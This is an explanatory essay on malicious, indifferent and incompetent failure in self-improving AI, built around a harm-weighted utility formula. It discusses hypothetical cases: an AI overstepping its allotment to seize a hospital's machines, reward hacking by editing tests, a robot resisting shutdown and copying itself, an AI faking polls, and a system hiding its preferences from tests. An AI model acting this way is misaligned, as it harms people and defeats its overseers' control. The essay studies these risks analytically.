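# Malice, Indifference and Incompetence as Failure Modes of Self-Improving AI

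## What self-improving AI is and how far it has come

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, tools, training or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), or builds its successor, so that the next version is more capable. Researchers call the repeated process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Such a system could do great harm through three kinds of failure. The failure is malicious if harming others is one of the system's goals, indifferent if the system pursues something else and disregards the harm, and incompetent if its goal is acceptable but its understanding or execution is faulty.

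### From Good's machine to the "seed AI"

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would therefore surpass them at designing machines. The machines it designed would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

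Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later gave the argument a more specific mechanism. A "seed AI" would start with modest abilities but understand its own source code well enough to rewrite it, and each rewrite would make it a better programmer for the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits his writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

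Today's systems fit that picture poorly. Nobody wrote the billions of weights in a language model by hand, and the model contains no readable program to edit. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's argument requires only a feedback process, which can run through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres together.

Whether the feedback ends in an explosion depends on how strong it is. Cunningham and colleagues separate two loops. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps in finding it. Let *a* be the percentage change in the flow of new improvements that comes directly from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Let *b* be the change in that flow from a 1% gain in AI capability, and *c* the change in capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. With human staff and computing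 power held constant, progress accelerates by itself only if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Below 1, growth slows and dies out. If *a* were 0.4 and *c* were 0.8 (invented numbers), *b* would have to exceed 0.75 to pass that threshold. Good's reasoning supports a positive *b*, but not any particular value. Economists have found that *a* is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find.

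### Three kinds of self-improvement

An AI agent is a language model wrapped in software that lets it work through a task in many steps. This software, called the scaffold, includes the model's instructions (prompts), the tools it can call, its memory and the checks on its output. An agent that can write code can rewrite much of its scaffold while the model stays the same. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) derives a rule that the gains from these rewrites level off unless the set of changes the agent can make keeps expanding. An agent may therefore keep improving even if its model never changes, since one new tool can make others possible.

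By late 2026 researchers had built many self-improving agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a study of the evidence behind self-improvement claims, cites Promptbreeder, which evolves its own prompts, and the Mendel Gödel Machine, a set of coding agents that improve by comparing variants. It also cites narrower systems for trading research and video understanding.

**Models that learn from their own outputs.** These models change their weights, usually through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. By late 2026 this was an ordinary stage in building a leading model, though people still largely chose the tasks and the graders. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which applies self-improvement to forecasting real events, uses the word "recursive"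 only when the parameters, skills and environment from one round become the input to the next. Forecasting suits the method because events eventually show which forecasts were right. Without such an outside check, a model can learn to repeat its own mistakes, and Scribner reports research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data.

Laboratory staff use the current AI model to write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results that lead to the next model, so no program has to modify itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in AP's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that models have played a supporting role of this kind for years. Companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do for this to count as self-improvement. Some include any AI contribution to improving models, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude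 models, uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

### How far the research loop had closed by late 2026

Most of the public evidence about laboratories concerns Anthropic, which has published more about its own automation than its competitors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

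A fixed test is easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic still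 saw a large gap in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

Anthropic released an automation index in September. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. It did not operate with full autonomy in any category of work. The index is based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records and graded by Claude models, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with some care. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks in September.

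On 5 November, the evaluation group METR published an outside assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained on a composite of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

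Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, uses it to estimate how much AI boosts research labour. Capability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute, so doubling the pace of overall progress through software alone requires algorithmic progress to be about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing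 for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. The estimate rests on a long chain of assumptions, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

None of this shows that an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that each one-point gain on a standard capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself, and that the return since the launch of coding agents had been about 9%. METR's doubling is compatible with that estimate, because a laboratory can speed up without being able to keep accelerating on constant staff and computing power. Still, Cunningham and colleagues thought the return was rising, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in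 May that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%.

### What would happen if the loop closed

Measuring the speed of recursive self-improvement (RSI) reveals little about what it would produce. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the outcome. In October, he had joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants picturing different futures.

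If the process does not fizzle out, the mildest of Conitzer's scenarios is a far stronger version of present AI that still works mainly in the digital world. In a more drastic one, AI acts directly in the physical world, running robots and factories, but reasons in terms people can follow. In the most extreme, its concepts are beyond human understanding, and asking people for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. Conitzer knows of no good argument for expecting one of these over the others. The evidence here is partly anecdotal, from a single event, but the economic models do leave a gap, because they describe how fast capability might grow and not what the system would do with it. In the most extreme scenario, it could be impossible to establish even the cause of a failure, because nobody could follow the system's reasons.

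Conitzer also tests the common claim that laboratories face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead although all would prefer that nobody did. In the model, two players each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts and an expected damage of *r* to each player. If the damages from two processes add up, there is a dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Above 1, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player. If a second process adds no danger to the first and *r* is above 1, there are two stable outcomes, one in which neither player starts and one in which both do. "They will do it anyway" is a reason to start only in the second outcome, and Conitzer suspects that players would end up there mainly out of habit.

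### Goals, rewards and reasoning

An AI system's *goal* is an outcome that its choices reliably tend towards even when circumstances change. Developers seldom write a goal into a modern model. They train the model and then have to find out what it pursues.

Theorists often represent an agent's goals with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4. The agent disregards anything that doesn't affect the number. Nobody can look up such a formula in a language model, but the idealisation makes it easier to reason about what a very consistent agent would do.

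*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to fix a program might edit the tests so that the broken program passes. Reward hacking does not require any wish to harm. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while working through a problem, before its answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of trouble, but it may omit or misstate what led to the answer.

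### One event with three causes

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has an automated research system working on its next model and lets it rent machines in a shared data centre. At two in the morning, the system moves a block of machines to its own training run, which the data centre's log records as one transfer. A hospital was using those machines to analyse emergency scans. The scans wait for three hours, and a stroke patient gets treatment too late.

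In the malicious version, the system took the machines because the hospital depended on them, passing over idle ones in the next rack. Delaying the scans was one of its goals, and the extra computing power was a bonus or a cover story.

Now suppose the system was indifferent. It was pursuing a better score for the next model. It had correct information about whose machines these were and what they did, but that information made no difference to its plan. It took the hospital's machines because they were the fastest available, and it would have taken the idle ones if those had been faster.

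In the incompetent version, the system would have left the machines alone if it had understood the situation. An out-of-date inventory listed them as spare test equipment, and the system took the low load at night as confirmation without asking anyone.

If the laboratory corrects the inventory and marks every machine that serves a hospital, it fixes the incompetent system. But this doesn't change the indifferent system, which already had the information, and it gives the malicious one a list of targets. Buying spare capacity would often keep the indifferent system away from the hospital's machines, because it has no reason to prefer them, but a malicious system would still want them. Greater capability may help an incompetent system's successor read the records correctly and avoid the mistake, but it makes a malicious or indifferent successor better at getting what it pursues. When a system's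 job is to build its successor, a wrong diagnosis could therefore make the next incident worse.

A lock on the hospital's machines would have prevented the transfer in all three versions. Afterwards, the incompetent system probably reports an access error and looks elsewhere, the indifferent system weighs getting past the lock against using other machines, and the malicious one looks for another way to hurt the hospital. Investigators cannot tell from the log which system they have. They would have to examine the chain of thought, which has known limits as evidence, and rerun the decision under changed conditions, for example with equally fast idle machines available or with the rack correctly labelled.

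## Malicious, indifferent and incompetent failure defined

One formula describes all three systems in the hospital case. Suppose that a system ranks its plans by

*U* = *G* − *w* × *H*,

where *G* is a plan's success at the system's goal, *H* is the harm the plan does to others, and *w* is the weight the system puts on that harm. The system has to work from its own estimates of *G* and *H*.

A malicious system has a *w* below zero, so harm adds to a plan's total and makes the plan more attractive. An indifferent system has a *w* at or near zero, so harm has little or no effect on how it compares plans. An incompetent system has an adequate *w* but estimates *G* or *H* wrongly, or it picks a good plan and makes a mistake in carrying it out. It might think that a busy rack is idle, overestimate what a training run will achieve, or mistype the rack's number.

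*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses nearly the same formula. It subtracts a multiple of the harm from the utility, and an agent is harm-averse if the multiplier is positive, harm-indifferent if it is zero and harm-seeking if it is negative. But the utility there is that of the person the agent serves, so a death already counts as a loss before the multiplier is applied. A harm-indifferent agent therefore trades harm for benefit one for one. In the formula here, *G* covers only the system's own goal, so a *w* of zero gives harm to the victim no weight.

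Defining harm also requires a baseline. Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under some default action, such as giving no treatment. In their example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments result in 80% survival. Under the second, however, one patient in ten dies who would have recovered untreated, while the first causes no such deaths. Survival rates alone don't show this difference, so a system needs some understanding of cause and effect before giving weight to harm can guide its choices.

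*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to train decision-making systems, with a harm penalty that the developers choose. With a language model, investigators have to infer *w* from its behavior.

### Two tests

A malicious system would cause harm even if it gained nothing from it, and would continue even if it understood the harm. An indifferent system would also continue if it understood the harm, but would have no reason to cause it if it gained nothing. An incompetent system would stop once it understood the harm.

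In an example with invented numbers, the hospital's machines are worth 10 to the system's goal, and taking them does 8 units of harm. Idle machines are a little slower, so they are worth 9, and taking them harms nobody. A malicious system with a *w* of −1 scores the hospital's machines at 18 and takes them. An indifferent system with a *w* of 0 scores them at 10 and also takes them. An incompetent system with a *w* of 1 should score them at 2, but its inventory wrongly lists them as spare equipment, so it scores them at 10 and takes them too.

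Investigators now rerun the decision. In one run they make the idle machines faster, which raises their value to 11. In another they restore the old speeds and correct the inventory.

| System | Original decision | Idle machines faster | Inventory corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (*w* = −1) | Hospital's, 18 to 9 | Hospital's, 18 to 11 | Hospital's, 18 to 9 |
| Indifferent (*w* = 0) | Hospital's, 10 to 9 | Idle, 11 to 10 | Hospital's, 10 to 9 |
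| Incompetent (*w* = 1) | Hospital's, 10 to 9 | Idle, 11 to 10 | Idle, 9 to 2 |

Only the malicious system gives up speed to hurt the hospital, and only the incompetent one changes its choice when the records are correct. If the fault lies in *G* or in the execution, the question about understanding has to be slightly broader: would the system stop if all its facts were correct and its actions had the effects it expected?

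The results can make a mildly malicious system look indifferent. With a *w* of −0.1, it scores the hospital's machines at 10.8 and the idle ones at 11, so it takes the idle ones. To detect its malice, investigators would have to make the two options equally fast, so that they differed only in harm. A system that recognises the rerun as a test could also hide its preference.

Ignorance and indifference can occur together. A system may not have known about the hospital but would have gone ahead even if it had. Correcting its inventory would not change its behaviour, so the system counts as indifferent even though it was also ignorant. In such cases, it helps to know what the system believed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an observer can estimate from an AI's behaviour how much harm it expects its decisions to cause.

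### Harm as an end, a means or a side effect

A system can intend harm without being malicious. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tests for intention by asking what the agent would do if it could get the outcome another way. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurance money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage standing, so he intends to collect it. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so its destruction is a side effect. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) used a similar test earlier to distinguish the death a bomber wants from one that is only a byproduct.

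Bob is indifferent in the formula's sense because he knows about the car but gives it too little weight. Ward and colleagues also describe a robot that resists being switched off because it could not fetch the coffee once it was off. The robot intends to resist, but it would have no reason to if the coffee were certain to arrive. If somebody gets hurt in the struggle, the injury serves *G*, and *w* may still be zero. A system is malicious only if it values the harm for its own sake.

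An agent that harms others only to make its threats credible is harder to classify. Suppose a system warns a rival that it will wipe the rival's data if the rival takes its machines, and the rival takes them anyway. Wiping the data won't bring the machines back, but it will make other systems believe the next threat. This looks like spite, but a spiteful system would wipe the data even if nobody could ever learn of it, and this system would then have no reason to.

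Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton make the same distinction in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, defining spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, "at least under some conditions". The qualification matters because *w* can vary. A system could put a negative weight on harm to those who have wronged it, or to one particular group, and a positive weight on harm to everyone else, so a test that omits the conditions that trigger malice will miss it.

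Macé and colleagues also want AI systems to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and they admit that good tests for distinguishing this from spite still have to be developed. The two are hard to tell apart in people too. A review they cite found that people taking revenge do not consciously consider deterrence and may act in ways that deterrence cannot explain.

### Whether malice needs a feeling

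The philosopher Peter Strawson described a similar trio of cases in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help, out of contempt for your existence, or from a wish to injure you. But you will resent the accident much less. Strawson was writing about attitudes between people, and it is far from clear that machines have such attitudes.

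Malice, as defined here, doesn't require feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* describes a dispute about whether evil action does. The philosopher Hillel Steiner defines evil acts as wrong acts that give the doer pleasure. Critics reply that a serial killer who tortures people without enjoying it is still an evildoer. Pleasure also isn't enough to make a person evil, since a man who cannot help feeling pleasure at others' pain, and is horrified by it, deserves pity. These cases favour defining malice by what an agent prefers and chooses. That definition also lets investigators look for malice in an AI system without first settling whether it feels anything.

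Lawyers use "malice" more broadly. A criminal-law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, *The Meaning of Malice* (2015), explains that malice in a murder case does not require hatred and includes indifference to whether the victim lives or dies. North Carolina recognises three forms: ill will, intentional killing without justification, and a "depraved heart". The difference can affect the sentence. An appeals court vacated a murder sentence in *State v. Mosley* because the jury had not specified which form of malice it found, according to the UNC School of Government's *State v. Mosley, Murder, and Depraved Heart Malice* (2017). Under the formula, someone with a depraved heart who does not care whether the victim lives is indifferent. A lawyer and an AI researcher who both call a system malicious may therefore mean different things.

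### The system's state and its cause

The value of *w* describes the system, not the people who built it. A careless engineer who types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the harm term can turn a safe design into a malicious system. A saboteur who wants people to suffer might delete the harm term from a power company's control software, leaving an indifferent system. People could also build malice in deliberately. A laboratory can use the system's state to predict how it will respond to better information or to a harmless alternative. Knowing what caused that state helps the laboratory prevent similar failures and helps a court decide whom to blame.

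*Some simple systems would be very harmful* (Omohundro, 2013) lists seven categories of harmful system, from bad to worse. It defines two of them by what the designers intended and the other five by what increases the system's utility.

| Category | What defines it | Place in the three-way scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | The designers meant it to be safe but designed it incorrectly | Any of the three, depending on the error |
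| Simplistic | The designers meant no harm, but harm follows | Usually indifferent |
| Greedy | It gains utility by controlling as much matter and free energy as possible | Indifferent |
| Destructive | It gains utility by using up free energy as fast as possible | Indifferent |
| Murderous | It gains utility by destroying other systems | Malicious |
| Sadistic | It gains utility by thwarting other systems' goals | Malicious |
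| Sadoprolific | It gains utility by creating as many other systems as possible and thwarting their goals | Malicious |

A destructive system need not be malicious, since it would consume an empty galaxy as readily as an inhabited one. A murderous system is closer to malice. Destroying an abandoned program may harm nobody, so the system counts as malicious only insofar as its targets, or those who depend on them, have something to lose. A sadistic system fits the formula almost exactly, since its utility rises as that of others falls.

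The baseline that Richens and colleagues use to define harm cannot be applied to the sadoprolific system. Its victims would not exist without it, so there is no default outcome in which they would have been better off. For this category, *H* has to count the frustration of goals directly.

Omohundro argues that a simple change to the utility function would turn a powerful autonomous system into any of the harmful forms. Systems in the later categories of his ranking would be especially hard to contain, because they have no positive goals that anyone could bargain over. However, he reports a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a destructive system unsure of its survival might agree to spare a protected zone in return for a better chance of destroying something elsewhere. Omohundro thinks such a deal would be very dangerous for both parties, with many opportunities for deception.

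### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

A user, or many systems together, can also cause harm that none of the three failures explains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.

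In misuse, a user has the system do harm that its developer did not intend. The malice is the user's, while the system may simply obey, or may have an adequate *w* but believe a lie about what the work is for. Making a system do what people want does not remove this danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

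Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not prevent the harm. Suppose twenty laboratories' systems each rent a little spare capacity, and on a busy night the hospital finds that none is left. Each system does almost no harm by itself, so even a high *w* in any one of them would make little difference.

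Shah and colleagues' categories of misalignment and mistakes largely cover malicious, indifferent and incompetent failure. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, while a mistaken system does not know that it will cause the harm. Malicious and indifferent systems both count as misaligned. Shah and colleagues have no separate category for malice, and none of their five worked scenarios involves harm as an end in itself.

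Incompetence does not exactly match what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, because they use "know" in a very broad sense. They look at whether the cause of the harm lies in the system and its training or in the outside world. If an AI jokes about death to a user at a funeral that nobody has told it about, that is a mistake. They also describe a trading system whose training rewards profits from fraud and penalises only the fraud that someone detects. The system might come to believe sincerely that its trades are legitimate. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment, because the training produced the false belief. Under the formula, the system could be incompetent, since it underestimates *H* and might stop if it understood. It could also be indifferent and have acquired a convenient belief. Only its response to the correction would show which it is.

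Unlike the three failures, Shah and colleagues' four areas group risks that call for similar countermeasures. They acknowledge that the areas overlap and leave gaps. They set mistakes aside because they expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They also leave goal drift, the unintended change of a system's goals over successive versions, to future work, which is a larger omission for a self-improving system than for an ordinary one.

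### Losing an ability and keeping it for the wrong goal

Machine-learning researchers draw a related distinction between two ways a system that does well in training can fail in new conditions. It may lose its ability to do anything sensible, or it may keep its abilities but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, apparently because it had learned to move right. Placing the coin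 at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) narrows the definition by requiring that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. This excludes cases in which it pursues something else because it can't do the intended task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters for a system that plans ahead. Better predictions will help if the system fails because it predicts the consequences of its actions badly, but if it has learned the wrong goal, they will help it plan more competently towards that goal.

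Loss of ability corresponds closely to incompetence. Goal misgeneralization concerns the content of *G* and leaves *w* open, so it does not correspond to indifference. The CoinRun agent has the wrong goal but harms nobody. A more powerful system with the wrong goal and an adequate *w* might be useless, but it would drop a plan once it predicted that the plan would badly hurt people. A system can also pursue exactly the goal its developers chose and still be indifferent, if they left harm out.

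In practice the two failures can be hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objects that researchers see only behaviour and cannot be sure what goal, if any, a system has learned. A wrong goal may also make a system look incapable. Langosco and colleagues faced a version of this problem, since their agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. Further experiments favoured moving right. Such experiments were possible in a simple game, but a large language model has many more possible goals.

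### Borderline cases

A model prompted to write a villain's lines is not malicious, because its goal is a convincing character and the victims are fictional. If the model has access to real machines and carries out the villain's plan on them, its choices under that prompt may fit a negative *w*. The prompt is part of the system, like the rest of the scaffold. Deleting it may cure the problem, which would identify the cause but would not make the earlier behaviour less malicious.

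Some systems give some weight to harm, but too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who feels some inclination to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, but lets the child drown because he does not want to dirty his clothes. Critics use the case against the theory that evildoers are completely unmoved by the moral reasons they ignore. It is also a problem for a definition of indifference that requires *w* to be exactly zero. In the hospital example, a system with a *w* of 0.1 scores the hospital's machines at 9.2 and still takes them. A system would spare the hospital only if its *w* exceeded 1/8, the extra gain divided by the extra harm.

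That threshold moves as the system becomes more capable. Suppose a successor can get 20 out of the hospital's machines and 10 out of the idle ones, while the harm stays at 8. It now needs a *w* above 1.25 to spare the hospital. A system with a *w* of 1 would have spared it before but now takes the machines, knowing exactly what will happen, although its values have not changed. A weight is therefore adequate only for a given range of stakes, and a developer who tests one version of a self-improving system cannot assume that the same weight will be enough for the next.

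The formula also doesn't specify who measures the harm. Shah and colleagues imagine a city-planning system that wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout. It fakes polls and hides complaints, believing residents would agree with it if they knew better. Its *w* may be high by its own measure of harm, but it knows the residents object and carries on anyway. It counts as indifferent if *H* includes what the residents regard as harm. Including this seems safer, because otherwise a system could justify any action by redefining what is good for people.

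The formula may not apply to a system with no stable goal. Langosco and colleagues check for this by comparing how likely the system's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if the system were a "device", following a fixed routine with no goal. If the device explanation fits better, the system has no *G*, and so no *w*. Harm from such a system most resembles incompetence, since the system neither aims at the harm nor accepts it as a side effect of pursuing a goal. But correcting its information may not help, because it may not be using the information to plan.

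### Malice and the taking of resources

The phrase "a malicious agent that appropriates resources" joins two independent properties. Malice depends on *w*, while taking resources is a behavior that systems with any value of *w* might show. A malicious system needs no extra machines to quietly mislabel a hospital's scans. Omohundro's greedy system takes everything it can reach without ill will toward anyone. The incompetent system in the hospital case took machines by mistake.

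A system seizing computing power is weak evidence of malice. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* that rational systems tend to acquire resources whatever their goals are. If malicious and indifferent systems are about equally likely to seize machines, a seizure barely changes the odds that a system is malicious rather than indifferent. It would be much stronger evidence of malice if the system gave up some of those machines to hurt someone when it had nothing else to gain.

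## Why an indifferent system would take resources

Omohundro's claim that rational systems tend to acquire resources, whatever their goals, does not depend on ill will. By this argument, a system can be expected to do serious harm if it meets five conditions:

- It pursues a goal in the world outside it, such as winning games, curing a disease or training a better successor.
- More computers, money or energy would raise its chance of success.
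- It can work this out.
- It gives too little weight to the people who would lose what it takes.
- It has the means to take it.

Critics dispute how often a real system would meet all five conditions and how many resources it would take if it did, but few deny that resources are useful.

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, treats this kind of danger as the main one. The institute expects that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will cause human extinction. MIRI argues that such AI would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that wrong goals in so capable a system would be lethal. This argument does not assume that the AI is malicious or incompetent.

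### From a chess robot to infrastructure profusion

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals and their own existence, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because it would then play no more games. It also steals resources, breaks into other machines and copies itself. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot bears no malice toward its victims. Its goal doesn't include people, so its *w* is zero in the formula *U* = *G* − *w* × *H*.

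*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you play better, you should try to get more. That conclusion follows for a robot with a *w* of zero, as long as the effort is worth it. A player with an adequate *w* would also have to consider the people who own the resources, whom the argument leaves out.

Bostrom generalised the argument in two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a system could have any level of intelligence and still pursue only paperclips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that a wide range of final goals gives an agent reason to seek the same few means: self-preservation, goal preservation, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's example of a system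 whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. Such a system would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate possible threats, and people are physical resources and might also be threats.

Yudkowsky (2008) warned against inferring the motives of machines from those of people, because humans occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds. The warning applies equally to people who expect a powerful AI to be kind and those who expect it to be cruel. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but can use your atoms for something else.

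If the orthogonality thesis is true, a very intelligent system need not have an adequate *w*, but the thesis does not establish how likely a low *w* is. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how a system with a low enough *w* might turn much of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, and humanity would lose its future as a side effect. He called this "infrastructure profusion".

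### When slight concern is not enough

Suppose a self-improving system has to train a successor that passes a fixed test. Its chance of success is 0.90 if it stays within its allotment of computers and 0.95 if it also takes another user's. The other user's loss counts as 1 unit of harm, and *w* is the weight the system gives to each unit. If the system scores each option by its chance of success minus the weighted harm, staying scores 0.90 and taking scores 0.95 − *w*, so the system takes the computers whenever *w* is below 0.05.

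A system with a *w* of 0.03 gives the other user some weight. It would leave the computers alone if they added only two points to its chance of success, and a laboratory that tested it with small gains might conclude that it cared about the user. But it takes the computers if they add five points, since 0.92 is more than 0.90.

If the extra computers would not help at all, only a malicious system would still take them. With a *w* of −0.1, such a system scores taking at 1.00 and staying at 0.90.

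The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many users a system would rob. Suppose each further user's computers halve the remaining chance of failure, so the chance of success rises by 5 percentage points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. A system with a *w* of 0.02 would rob two users and then stop, while one with a *w* of zero would keep going as long as taking more had no drawback for it.

The argument so far assumes that a resource promotes a goal by raising the chance of achieving it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that philosophers' existing accounts support the alarming version of the convergence thesis.

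### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The example assumes that more computers help. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a more general claim about which actions serve most goals.

They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each and the chances that an action leads to one state or another. A reward function *R* gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the reward that an optimal policy can expect to collect from state *s* onwards. Turner and colleagues define the power that an agent has in *s* as

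Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could expect to do from here if nobody yet knew its goal. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

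In a slightly simplified version of the paper's main example, an agent can shut down, go left into a room or go right into another room with more options. It can settle in the shutdown state, in one spot on the left or in either of two spots on the right. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four places in 24 ways, each giving a different reward function. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward settles wherever the 4 is, which is shutdown in 6 cases, the left in 6 and the right in 12. Going right is therefore best twice as often as going left, and avoiding shutdown is best in three quarters of the cases.

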